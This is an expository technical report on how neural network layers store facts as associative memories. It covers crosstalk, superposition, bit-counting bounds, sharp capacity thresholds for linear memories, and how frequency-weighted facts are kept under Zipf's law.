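# The storage capacity of associative memories and factual lookup in neural networks

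## Storing facts in a layer of a neural network

An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives a cue linked to that item, such as "Paris" for "France". Neural networks can work this way, and large language models do so on a huge scale. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without a database, using only a fixed set of numbers learned in training. The storage capacity of an associative memory is the largest number of links it can hold and still return correctly. Teuvo Kohonen described networks of this kind in 1972, and John Hopfield did so in 1982.

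A layer of a neural network stores its facts on top of one another in the same weights. It can therefore hold many more facts than it has neurons, but every answer it returns includes some interference from the other facts.

### Vectors, matrices and a list of capitals

A network represents a word or a name as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. This vector is called the word's embedding. The dimension $d$ may be a few dozen in small experiments and runs to thousands in language models. Multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results gives their inner product, which is used to compare them. For vectors of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

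A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each coordinate of the output is the inner product of the input with one row of the matrix. A matrix that maps $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers has $d^2$ entries, called parameters, which training adjusts.

To store a list of countries and their capitals, a layer must map each country's embedding $e$ to an output that has a larger inner product with the vector $u$ of that country's capital than with the vector of any other capital on the list. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) sets up the problem this way. The pair France–Paris is an association, with $e_{\text{France}}$ as its key and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ as its value. If the output for France has an inner product of 0.9 with the vector for Paris, 0.3 with Rome's and 0.1 with Lima's, the layer recalls Paris,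 with a margin of 0.6 over Rome, the next highest.

This test, top-1 retrieval, is lenient because Paris only has to score higher than every other candidate on the list. The output need not equal the vector for Paris or even be very close to it. Hopfield's networks had to reproduce the stored pattern, and this difference affects capacity considerably.

### The place of the layer in a language model

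Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step for one token at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta^{\text{attention}}_\ell + \Delta^{\text{MLP}}_\ell .$$

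Each layer has two parts, and each adds its output to the running vector $h$. Attention carries information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token by comparing the final vector with that token's vector. This is how the earlier example chose between Paris and Rome, but with the whole vocabulary as the list of options.

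The correct completion of "The capital of France is" depends on two tokens at different positions, "capital" and "France". In the one-layer transformer that Nichani and colleagues analyse, attention selects these tokens and adds their embeddings, and the MLP layer receives the sum as its key. "President" and "France" produce a different key. The same paper proves that attention matrices can also store associations, but most work on capacity concerns the MLP layer.

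In its plain form, an MLP layer computes $B\,\sigma(Ax)$. The matrix $A$ turns the $d$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, one for each neuron. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $B$ then turns the $m$ numbers back into $d$ numbers. Typically $m$ is four times $d$, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). With $d = 4{,}096$, a single layer therefore has 16,384 neurons and 134 million parameters. Most current models use a gated version with a third matrix $G$, which computes $B\,(Ax \odot \sigma(Gx))$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

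Mor Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), proposed treating each neuron as one memory. In this view, a row of $A$ is the pattern that switches the neuron on, and a column of $B$ is what the neuron then adds to the output. They call the rows "keys", but in this report the key is the vector that comes in with the question. If every neuron held exactly one fact, the layer described above could hold at most 16,384 facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, argue that storing facts in individual neurons falls short of the rate at which language models appear to hold them. An account that matches this rate has to let facts share neurons.

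### Directions that nearly avoid each other

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If names needed exactly orthogonal embeddings, a network with $d = 4{,}096$ could distinguish at most 4,096 names. It can distinguish far more if the embeddings are allowed to overlap slightly.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short argument for the typical size of the inner product of two random vectors of length 1. If we rotate the space so that the first vector points along the first axis, the inner product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical inner product is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is 0.016, which corresponds to an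 angle within one degree of a right angle. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive limiting distributions for such angles, including the smallest and largest among many vectors. Their results make precise what they call the "folklore" that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal.

In a large collection, every pair of vectors needs a small inner product, not just the average pair, since one exception could confuse two countries. The chance that a given pair has an inner product beyond $\pm t$ is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs among $N$ vectors, so the chance that any pair exceeds this limit is below $N^2 e^{-dt^2/2}$. If $N$ is smaller than $e^{dt^2/4}$, this chance is less than 1, so a collection in which every pair stays within the limit must exist. For $t = 0.2$, 1,000 dimensions have room for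 about 22,000 directions, and 4,096 dimensions have room for about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The embeddings in real language models cluster, as Garcia and colleagues stress, so those for France and Italy probably overlap far more than the $1/\sqrt{d}$ typical of random embeddings. This extra overlap makes interference worse. Training can also arrange embeddings in useful ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose learned embeddings encode the facts themselves. Random embeddings provide a baseline for both effects.

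Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the name superposition to representing more features than a network has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text mentions France". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, which requires that the directions representing the features overlap and that a single decoder can read every feature back to a stated accuracy. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero, so a decoder cannot distinguish an input with all three features from one with none.

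The smallest example of superposition stores two features in one number. A mention of France adds 1, and a mention of Peru subtracts 1. Applying a ReLU to the number recovers France, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers Peru. The scheme fails only when a text mentions both, because the two cancel and the number is 0, as it is for a text that mentions neither. If each country appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear in one text out of ten thousand. Superposition is useful when features are rare, but this example also needs the ReLU, because the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

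Facts can share weights in the same way. In the simplest associative memory, each stored pair adds a small amount to every entry of a $d \times d$ matrix, so the same $d^2$ numbers hold the sum of thousands of pairs. Looking up France then returns a strong signal from the France–Paris pair and a faint one from each of the others. These faint signals are the crosstalk that limits how many pairs a linear memory can store.

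### How many bits a set of facts takes

Overlapping directions do not make storage free, and a counting argument puts a minimum price on it. Suppose there are $F$ keys, each with one of $V$ possible answers, and the answers follow no rule. The first key has $V$ possibilities, the second again $V$, and so on, which makes $V^F$ possible tables of facts. A network that takes up $B$ bits can be in at most $2^B$ different states. Each state gives one answer to each key, hence one table. For the network to be able to hold whichever table comes up, $2^B$ must be at least $V^F$, or

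$$B \ge F \log_2 V .$$

The argument holds whatever the network's internal structure. If there are 50,000 facts and each has 50,000 possible answers, each fact takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, and the whole table takes about 780,000 bits, or just under 100 kilobytes.

The bound assumes that the answers follow no rule, and a known rule lowers it. If each of 195 countries can have any of 195 cities as its capital, the bound is 1,483 bits. If no two countries can share a capital, fewer tables are possible and the bound drops to about 1,207 bits. This is why experimenters use randomly generated facts when they want to measure lookup alone, which is the return of a stored answer that the network could not work out from a rule.

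The bound still limits a network that is allowed some errors. Nichani and colleagues prove that, on the loss used to train language models, a network with too few bits to store every fact does no better on average than one that stores the $B/\log_2 V$ most common facts perfectly and guesses uniformly among the possible answers for the rest.

The bound is on the number of bits. Garcia and colleagues state it in terms of parameters by assuming that each one holds a constant number of bits. Without such an assumption, a single number of unlimited precision could store the whole table in its digits. Some published constructions store $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, but each parameter needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total is still about $N$ bits.

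Measured capacity also depends on which parameters are counted. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random triples of the form (Paris, capital_of, France). One network stored 49,920 triples with only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table. By the counting bound, those facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or more than 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters, which is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The embeddings, which were trained on the same facts and made up 99 per cent of all parameters, must hold the rest. With the embeddings included, the network stored about 2 bits per parameter. Nichani and colleagues can leave the embeddings out of their count because theirs are random and fixed independently of the facts.

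A given network may need far more than the minimum set by the bound. Garcia and colleagues define capacity as the largest number of facts such that, for every table of that many facts, some setting of the parameters stores the table. Basareh and colleagues define it as the size of the largest dataset that a model gets completely right after training. Training may fail to find a setting that exists, so the two numbers can differ. Researchers can prove mathematically that suitable settings exist or that none do. They can measure what training finds through controlled experiments on random facts, whose information content they know exactly. Only studies of pretrained language models can show where and how those models store ordinary facts, but researchers seldom know which facts the training data contained or how often each appeared.

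### Directions, associations and functions

"Capacity" also refers to several different counts, and results that seem to contradict each other are sometimes about different ones. Shi and colleagues list seven, three of which matter for facts: how many directions a layer can represent, how many associations it can store, and how many functions it can compute.

The number of directions grows exponentially with $d$, but the number of facts a layer can store is limited by its parameters. A vector for France and a vector for Paris do not record that the two belong together. The parameters must store that link, which takes 15.6 bits per fact in the example above. If each parameter holds one bit, the MLP layer with 134 million parameters has room for about 8.6 million facts. That is about 500 per neuron, but far fewer than the $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions available in the same space.

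A network can also compute functions that combine features, such as "the text mentions France and the text asks for a capital", and the output must be correct for every combination of inputs that can occur. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons a network needs to compute $k$ such pairwise ANDs when inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Representing the $k$ results can take as few as $\log k$ neurons, up to a constant factor, but computing them takes at least about $\sqrt{k \log k}$. The proof is again a counting argument. If a network design can compute any ordered list of $k$ ANDs, its parameters must specify the list, and specifying it takes about $k \log k$ bits. It follows that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ functions, where $n^2$ is the number of weights in an $n \times n$ matrix.

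So the number of parameters limits both how many associations a network can store and how many functions it can compute, but the two should still be kept distinct. A table of facts could list the ANDs, with a line for every pair of inputs that might be active, but Adler and Shavit point out that this takes far more bits than a network that computes them. Their lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and a network for a single fixed list can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes every pairwise AND of $N$ inputs readable from a layer whose width grows only as $\log^8 N$, although for a million inputs $\log_2^8 N$ is 25 billion.

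## The capacity of a linear memory

The simplest layer that can store a list of capitals is a single matrix $W$ with no nonlinear function before or after it. Since 2026, mathematicians have known exactly how many facts the best such matrix can hold when the keys and values are random and the dimension is large.

### A sum of outer products

To store the pair France–Paris, multiply every coordinate of the value $u_{\text{Paris}}$ by every coordinate of the key $e_{\text{France}}$. The $d^2$ products form a matrix called the outer product, written $u_{\text{Paris}}\,e_{\text{France}}^\top$. The memory for $n$ pairs is the sum of their outer products:

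$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k e_k^\top .$$

Adding a fact means adding one outer product, and subtracting that product deletes the fact. Neuroscientists call this kind of rule Hebbian, after Donald Hebb, because it strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

The idea came out of a debate about holograms, which some researchers in the 1960s took as a model of human memory because a hologram spreads every stored image over the whole plate. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive. Their device was a matrix of on-off switches. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, instead let each matrix entry accumulate products, which gives the formula above. James Anderson and Shun-ichi Amari published related models the same year.

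Kohonen also pointed out that a pattern can serve as its own key, so that any part of it recalls the rest. He stored two patterns of 140 points in the same 4,000 randomly connected memory elements, and a fragment of either pattern recalled most of the whole. Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) added feedback to this scheme. The network repeatedly takes its output as its next input, which turns a sufficiently large fragment into the complete memory.

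### Signal and crosstalk

Multiplying $W$ by the key $e_i$ gives

$$W e_i = \underbrace{(e_i^\top e_i)\,u_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k\neq i}(e_k^\top e_i)\,u_k}_{\text{crosstalk}} .$$

If the keys have length 1, the signal equals the correct value $u_i$. Orthogonal keys eliminate the crosstalk, but they limit $n$ to at most $d$. The split into signal and crosstalk, and the word "crosstalk" itself, go back to Kohonen.

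The score of a candidate answer $j$ is the inner product of this output with $u_j$. Each stored pair $k$ contributes $(e_k^\top e_i)(u_j^\top u_k)$ to it. For random vectors both factors are about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so the product is about $1/d$, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the $n$ contributions cancel, and what remains grows only as the square root of their number. The crosstalk in a score therefore has a standard deviation of about

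$$\frac{\sqrt n}{d}.$$

The score of a wrong answer also contains two larger terms. One arises because the wrong value overlaps slightly with the right value, and the other because the wrong answer's key overlaps slightly with the key in the question. Each is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size regardless of how many facts the matrix holds, so they matter only while $n$ is not much larger than $d$.

When $d = 100$ and $n = 100$, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 99 independent Gaussian numbers typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so crosstalk alone would give the strongest competitor a score of about 0.25. The two extra terms raise this to about 0.43. The right answer scores about 1, so retrieval is safe.

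With $n = 1{,}000$ in the same matrix, the standard deviation is 0.32. The largest of 999 Gaussian numbers is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest competitor scores about 1.0, or 1.1 with the extra terms. That is as high as the right answer's typical score, and the memory gets roughly two keys in three wrong.

### Restoring a pattern and choosing from a list

At $n = 1{,}000$ the output is a very poor copy of the stored value. The crosstalk vector has a length of about $\sqrt{n/d} = 3.2$, three times that of the stored value. The memory still retrieves the right value for a third of the keys because the crosstalk points in a roughly random direction, so only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length falls along any one candidate.

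A Hopfield network has no list to choose from, so it lacks this advantage. It stores patterns of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and every neuron must recover its value from the sign of the sum it receives. With the weights scaled so that the signal in this sum is $\pm1$, each of the other patterns adds a term of size $1/\sqrt d$. The crosstalk at each neuron therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is $\sqrt d$ times larger than that of the crosstalk in a score. As a result, $n$ has to stay well below $d$.

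Hopfield estimated the limit at about $0.15d$ patterns, according to *Attractor Metabolic Networks*, and Daniel Amit and colleagues later derived $0.138d$. At that load the standard deviation is 0.37, so about 0.4 per cent of the neurons go wrong at the first step, and feedback still keeps the errors few. *On the Maximum Storage Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (Folli, Leonetti and Ruocco, 2017) cites earlier work in which retrieval errors diverge when the number of patterns passes about 14 per cent of the network's size. If every neuron has to be exactly right, the outer-product rule stores only $d/(4\ln d)$ patterns, according to *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks*. For $d = 1{,}000$ that is 36 patterns instead of 138. The same paper puts the limit for random patterns under any rule at $2d$.

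*TANSAR* (2026), a paper on memories whose entries can be edited, shows that if the values are orthonormal, the mean squared length of the crosstalk is at least $n/d - 1$ for every possible set of keys. A memory that must return nearly the exact vector can therefore hold only slightly more than $d$ pairs. If the output only has to be matched to the nearest of a few thousand known values, *TANSAR* quotes a capacity of about 250,000 pairs at $d = 2{,}048$. *Attractor Metabolic Networks* reports that the capacity of a Hopfield network grows as $d^2$ when the network has the even easier task of telling stored patterns from new ones.

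Most of the gap between $d$ and $d^2$ disappears when capacity is measured in bits. A Hopfield pattern contains $d$ bits, so $0.138d$ patterns contain $0.138d^2$ bits, or about a seventh of a bit per matrix entry. A choice among $n$ answers contains only $\log_2 n$ bits, so the same matrix can return many more of these choices than full patterns.

### One answer for each key

Nichani and colleagues proved a rigorous version of the crosstalk estimate for keys and values that are random unit vectors, with no two keys sharing an answer. If $d^2$ exceeds $n$ times a certain power of $\log n$, the plain outer-product matrix retrieves all $n$ facts with high probability.

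The proof considers the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds one competitor's. This margin has mean 1 and variance about $2/d + 2n/d^2$. For $d = n = 100$ the standard deviation is 0.2, so the competitor scores higher only if the margin falls more than five standard deviations below its mean. The margin is a polynomial of degree four in the random coordinates, and a general inequality for such polynomials bounds the probability that it is negative. Summing this bound over all pairs of a key and a competitor gives the sufficient condition $d^2 \ge C\,n(\log n)^4$ for some constant $C$.

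The theorem requires each key to have a different answer because shared answers increase the variance of the scores. If Paris were the right answer for half of the $n$ keys, its score on a question about Peru would include the overlap of Peru's key with each of those $n/2$ keys. Each overlap would keep its full size, because it is multiplied by the inner product of $u_{\text{Paris}}$ with itself, which is 1. The sum of these overlaps would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/2d}$, so the memory would fail once $n$ is comparable to $d$.

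Better weights do not help much here. If there are only two possible answers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, the choice depends only on the sign of $(u_1-u_2)^\top W e$, so $W$ affects it only through the $d$ numbers in the vector $(u_1-u_2)^\top W$. This restriction matters because many ordinary relations have few answers. For example, millions of people share a country of birth. Memories with a nonlinear function do not have this restriction.

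Two further results in the paper make the outer-product matrix a plausible model of what a network might learn. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss that falls as the right answer's score rises produces exactly this matrix. All the answers also stay correct when each weight is rounded to a number of bits proportional to $\log d$, so the capacity does not depend on storing information in the weights' low-order digits.

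Nichani and colleagues also trained linear memories on the usual language-model loss and recorded the largest $n$ at which accuracy reached 99 per cent. The number of weights needed grew as $n\log n$. The fourth power of the logarithm in the theorem was therefore an artefact of the proof, but the experiments could not show whether one power is necessary.

### The exact threshold

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved a threshold for how many facts a linear memory can store when $W$ can be any matrix, even one chosen with full knowledge of the keys and values. The coordinates of the keys and values are independent Gaussian numbers, scaled to give each vector a length of about 1. As the number of facts $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow, the probability that some matrix retrieves every fact tends to 1 if $d^2/(n\ln n)$ stays above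 2, and to 0 if it stays below 2.

A short argument about extreme values predicts the constant. The right answer scores about 1, and each competitor's score is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt n/d$. A Gaussian number exceeds $t$ standard deviations with a probability of about $e^{-t^2/2}$, which falls to $1/n$ at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. The largest of $n$ competitors therefore scores about $\sqrt{2\ln n}\cdot\sqrt n/d$. This equals 1 when

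$$d^2 = 2n\ln n .$$

The argument describes a typical key in the plain outer-product memory. The right answer's score also contains crosstalk, which lowers it for some keys. Among $n$ keys, the lowest such score is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations below 1, while that key's strongest competitor is about as far above zero as any other key's. For every key to be recalled correctly, these two distances must add up to less than 1, so the standard deviation must be half as large as for a typical key, and $d^2$ four times as large. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain rule succeeds if $d^2/(n\ln n)$ stays above 8, and they remark that the constant cannot be smaller for this rule.

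Between 2 and 8, the plain rule already works for nearly every key, and the proof that 2 is enough adds a correction for the rest. It reserves a block of coordinates in every key and value and builds the outer-product memory on the remaining coordinates. Some keys then have a negative or very small margin. For these keys alone, it adds outer products in the reserved block, each weighted to match the shortfall. The block holds comparatively few pairs, so its crosstalk is small. Its coordinates are also independent of the others, so the corrections do not systematically favour the competitors that lowered the margins.

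This proves that good matrices exist, but it is not a practical way to construct them. The reserved share of the coordinates is $(\ln n)^{-1/8}$, which shrinks to zero so slowly that it is still 74 per cent for 46,500 facts.

The proof that no matrix works below the threshold starts with each requirement written as a comparison. The right answer for key $i$ beats competitor $j$ only if $(u_i-u_j)^\top W e_i$ is positive. If there are nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of these quantities is zero for every $W$, then no $W$ can make all the quantities positive. Below the threshold, such weights exist with probability tending to 1.

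The threshold converts directly into bits. With $n\ln n = d^2/2$ and $\log_2 n$ bits per fact, the matrix stores

$$\frac{n\log_2 n}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72$$

bits per parameter. The figure holds even if every weight is a real number of unlimited precision. For $d = 1{,}000$ the formula gives about 46,500 facts in a million weights, compared with about 13,200 for the plain rule. (If no two keys share an answer, a table of facts takes slightly fewer bits, as with the capitals earlier. At this size that lowers 0.72 to 0.65, and the difference vanishes as $n$ grows.)

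Both counts of facts are probably too low. The largest of $n$ Gaussian numbers approaches $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ very slowly from below: for $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the true value is about 3.2. Real memories thus face weaker competition than the limit suggests. From a simplified model, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture the correction

$$d^2 \approx n\,(2\ln n - 3\ln\ln n).$$

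They tested the correction by training memories of seven different dimensions and finding the load at which the weights grew largest, a sign that a solution is about to disappear. The fitted coefficient was −2.97, against the predicted −3. With the correction, a memory with $d = 1{,}000$ holds about 66,700 facts, or 1.07 bits per parameter. For $d = 100$, the count rises from about 755 to about 1,200. If the correction is accurate at this small size, a better choice of weights would let the same $100\times100$ matrix store all 1,000 facts, which the plain rule could not do.

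### How the best weights do it

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently obtained the constant 2 with a method that also shows what the best matrix looks like. The original problem is hard because all keys share one list of answers, so changing $W$ to help one key also changes the answers' scores for all the others in related ways. They replaced this problem with a decoupled model, in which each key has its own freshly drawn list of wrong answers.

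A counting argument gives the scale of the capacity. A random matrix gives the right answer for one key with probability $1/n$, and for all $n$ keys with probability $n^{-n} = e^{-n\ln n}$. With $d^2$ adjustable numbers, one can hope to find a matrix that gets every key right as long as $n\ln n$ is at most of order $d^2$. A method from statistical physics, which calculates how much of the space of matrices satisfies every requirement, gives the precise limit $n\ln n/d^2 = 1/2$, or equivalently $d^2/(n\ln n) = 2$.

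They have since proved this limit for the decoupled model. That proof and the one by Barnfield and colleagues together establish that sharing the list does not reduce capacity, at least when $W$ is unrestricted.

The decoupled model also covers matrices of reduced rank, which arise when two linear layers are connected through a narrower layer of $m$ units. The limit on $n\ln n/d^2$ is 0.31 for $m = d/4$, 0.46 for $m = d/2$ and 0.50 for $m = d$, so halving the width from $d$ lowers capacity only slightly. At $m = d/4$, the two layers together have half as many weights as the full matrix but hold 62 per cent as many facts in the limit, or about 0.89 bits per parameter. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the original problem can also reach these reduced-rank capacities. Whether it can exceed them is still open, although the original and decoupled models failed at the same load in their experiments.

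They then trained memories with $d = 150$ and compared the scores of right and wrong answers, scaled so that the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1. Under the plain rule, the right answers also had a standard deviation of 1, so many scored far higher than necessary while others fell below the highest-scoring wrong answer. Training barely changed the distribution of the wrong answers but moved the right answers into a narrow band just above $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where the highest-scoring wrong answer lies. The best weights gain their fourfold advantage over the plain rule by reducing the margin for keys that have more than they need and increasing it for keys that have too little.

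All these thresholds assume random embeddings, but Giorlandino and colleagues show that the threshold stays the same when Gaussian embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, as long as they vary in every direction, because $W$ can compensate for the difference. The plain rule does not make this adjustment. Neither paper covers tight clusters of related names, such as the countries of one continent.

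### Keeping the answer on a shortlist

A memory loaded beyond its threshold can either drop some facts, preferably the rarest, or store them all and retrieve them less precisely. Barnfield and colleagues analysed the second option by letting $n$ grow in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithmic factor, so that the number of weights per fact stays constant. Perfect top-1 retrieval is then impossible, but the right answer may still rank near the top. That could be enough inside a deep network, where later layers can narrow the choice.

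Their criterion requires the right answer to score higher than the average of its $k$ strongest competitors, which guarantees it a place among the top $k$. This is slightly stricter than necessary, but it makes the search for $W$ a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. For a shortlist that makes up a fixed fraction $r = k/n$ of all answers, they derive a critical value of $n/d^2$ below which the criterion holds for all but a vanishing fraction of the keys. This value is about 0.12 for $r = 1$ per cent and about 0.29 for $r = 15$ per cent. In simulations with $d = 600$ and a load of 0.28, the ranks of the right answers closely matched the theoretical prediction that practically all of them fall in the top 5 or 6 per cent.

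For $d = 1{,}000$, a load of 0.12 means about 123,000 facts, compared with 46,500 under the corresponding limit for top-1 retrieval. In theory, each right answer ranks in the top 0.4 per cent, or among about 470 candidates. Narrowing the list that far provides about 8 bits per fact, whereas identifying one answer out of 46,500 provides 15.5. The memory therefore stores about 1 bit per parameter instead of 0.72, so most of the increase in the number of facts comes from storing less about each one.

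## Which facts a full memory keeps when some are more frequent

A memory that has to drop some facts does the least harm by dropping those that rarely come up. In text, a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. Zipf's law describes this pattern for words, with the frequency of the word ranked $x$ roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, the second item is a quarter as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. Theorists usually assume that facts follow the same law.

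### Weighting the stored pairs

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, applied this assumption to a linear memory. They draw questions at random according to the frequencies $p(x)$ and define the error as the probability of a wrong answer, so a rare fact hardly affects it. Their memory is the sum of outer products from the last section, with a weight $q(x)$ for each pair:

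$$W_q = \sum_x q(x)\,u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the right answer to key $x$. The embeddings are random and stay fixed. Many keys share each answer (in most of the experiments, 100 keys share five answers), so the memory has room for only about $d$ facts and not $d^2$.

On a question about fact $x$, the signal is now $q(x)$, and every key that belongs to a wrong answer adds crosstalk of about its own weight divided by $\sqrt d$ to that answer's score. Up to logarithmic factors, the memory therefore retrieves fact $x$ if

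$$q(x) > \sqrt{Q/d},$$

where $Q$ is the largest sum of squared weights over the keys of any one answer. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so only their ratios matter.

In an example with $d = 100$, $\alpha = 2$ and 1,000 facts, each of five orthogonal answer vectors is correct for every fifth fact. If all the facts have weight 1, each answer's score contains crosstalk from about 200 keys. This crosstalk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200/100} \approx 1.4$, while the signal is 1. The memory answers about 40 per cent of questions correctly, for common and rare facts alike, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

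One remedy is to weight each fact by its frequency, which amounts to adding its outer product once for every time it appears, but crosstalk from frequent facts can then exceed the signal of rare ones. The first fact has weight 1 and the tenth has weight 0.01. On a question about the tenth fact, the first fact alone contributes crosstalk of about 0.1, ten times the signal. In nearly half of all cases, this crosstalk is positive and large enough to make the first fact's answer win. Only the first three facts, which account for 83 per cent of questions, have a signal above 0.1. The memory gets roughly 10 per cent of all questions wrong.

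Suppose instead that the memory stores only the 20 most frequent facts, all with weight 1. Each answer has four keys, so the crosstalk in a score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the memory gets practically all 20 facts right. These facts account for 97 per cent of questions, so the error falls to between 2 and 3 per cent, nearly all of it on facts that the memory does not contain. Frequency weighting did worse because it gave the most frequent fact a far larger margin than necessary, and the excess added noise to the scores for all the others.

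The gap widens as memories grow. Frequency weighting retrieves about the $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ most frequent facts, which leaves an error of order $d^{-(\alpha-1)/(2\alpha)}$. Storing the $d$ most frequent facts with equal weight, or slightly fewer because of a logarithmic factor, leaves an error of order $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 2$, the errors are of order $d^{-1/4}$ and $d^{-1}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times the dimension with frequency weighting and ten times with equal weighting.

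Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti prove that no choice of weights made without regard to the answers can guarantee a better exponent than $\alpha - 1$. A sharp cut-off is not essential for reaching this exponent, as long as the weights are flattened enough. Their formula for weights of the form $p(x)^\rho$ implies that $\rho = 1/(2\alpha)$ also reaches it, up to logarithmic factors. With $\alpha = 2$, each fact is weighted by the fourth root of its frequency, so the tenth fact weighs about a third as much as the first, compared with a hundredth if facts were weighted by frequency itself.

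### Too little memory or too little data

A memory of unlimited size would still get a fact wrong if the fact never occurred in training. After $T$ random examples, this error is of order $T^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$. For the best weighting, the two limits simply add up:

$$\text{error} \approx d^{-(\alpha-1)} + T^{-(1-1/\alpha)} ,$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The terms are equal when $T = d^\alpha$, which is roughly how many examples it takes for the fact in place $d$ to turn up once. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$ that is a million examples. Beyond this point more data helps very little, because the memory has no room for the additional facts. Simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples followed the formula closely.

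The exponent for $d$ applies only to memories with few answers. If every key has its own answer, a linear memory can hold about $d^2$ facts, up to a logarithmic factor, by the sharp threshold, and keeping the most frequent ones leaves an error of order $d^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Nichani and colleagues use their counting argument to derive a matching limit, showing that a model of $B$ bits cannot do better than order $B^{-(\alpha-1)}$ on the loss used to train language models.

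The loss of real language models also falls as a power of their size and of the amount of training data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti do not claim that the formula above explains this, and prefer to think of a transformer as a combination of many hidden memories rather than one large one. The exponents also depend heavily on $\alpha$, so a prediction for facts would need a value of $\alpha$ measured for facts. For words $\alpha$ is close to 1, and with $\alpha = 1.1$, halving the error of a memory with few answers would take about a thousand times the dimension.

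### What gradient descent stores

Training sets the weights $q(x)$ only indirectly. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), gradient descent with fixed embeddings always builds a weighted sum of outer products, so the question is which weights it produces.

The first gradient step from an empty matrix gives weights roughly proportional to frequency, which is the poor scheme from the example. Later steps correct this because the gradient multiplies each fact's outer product by both its frequency and the probability that the memory still assigns to wrong answers. Once the memory assigns 99 per cent probability to the right answer for a common fact, that fact's contribution to the gradient is only a hundredth of its full size, and rarer facts can catch up.

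*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) calculates exactly how rarer facts catch up in the simplest case, with orthogonal keys and two possible answers. After enough training time $t$, the margin of a fact is about $\ln(ct)$, where $c$ is proportional to its frequency. A fact that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same margin. At any moment its margin is smaller by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and this gap matters less as all the margins grow. If the memory has room for every fact, frequency therefore affects when it learns a fact but hardly affects the final result.

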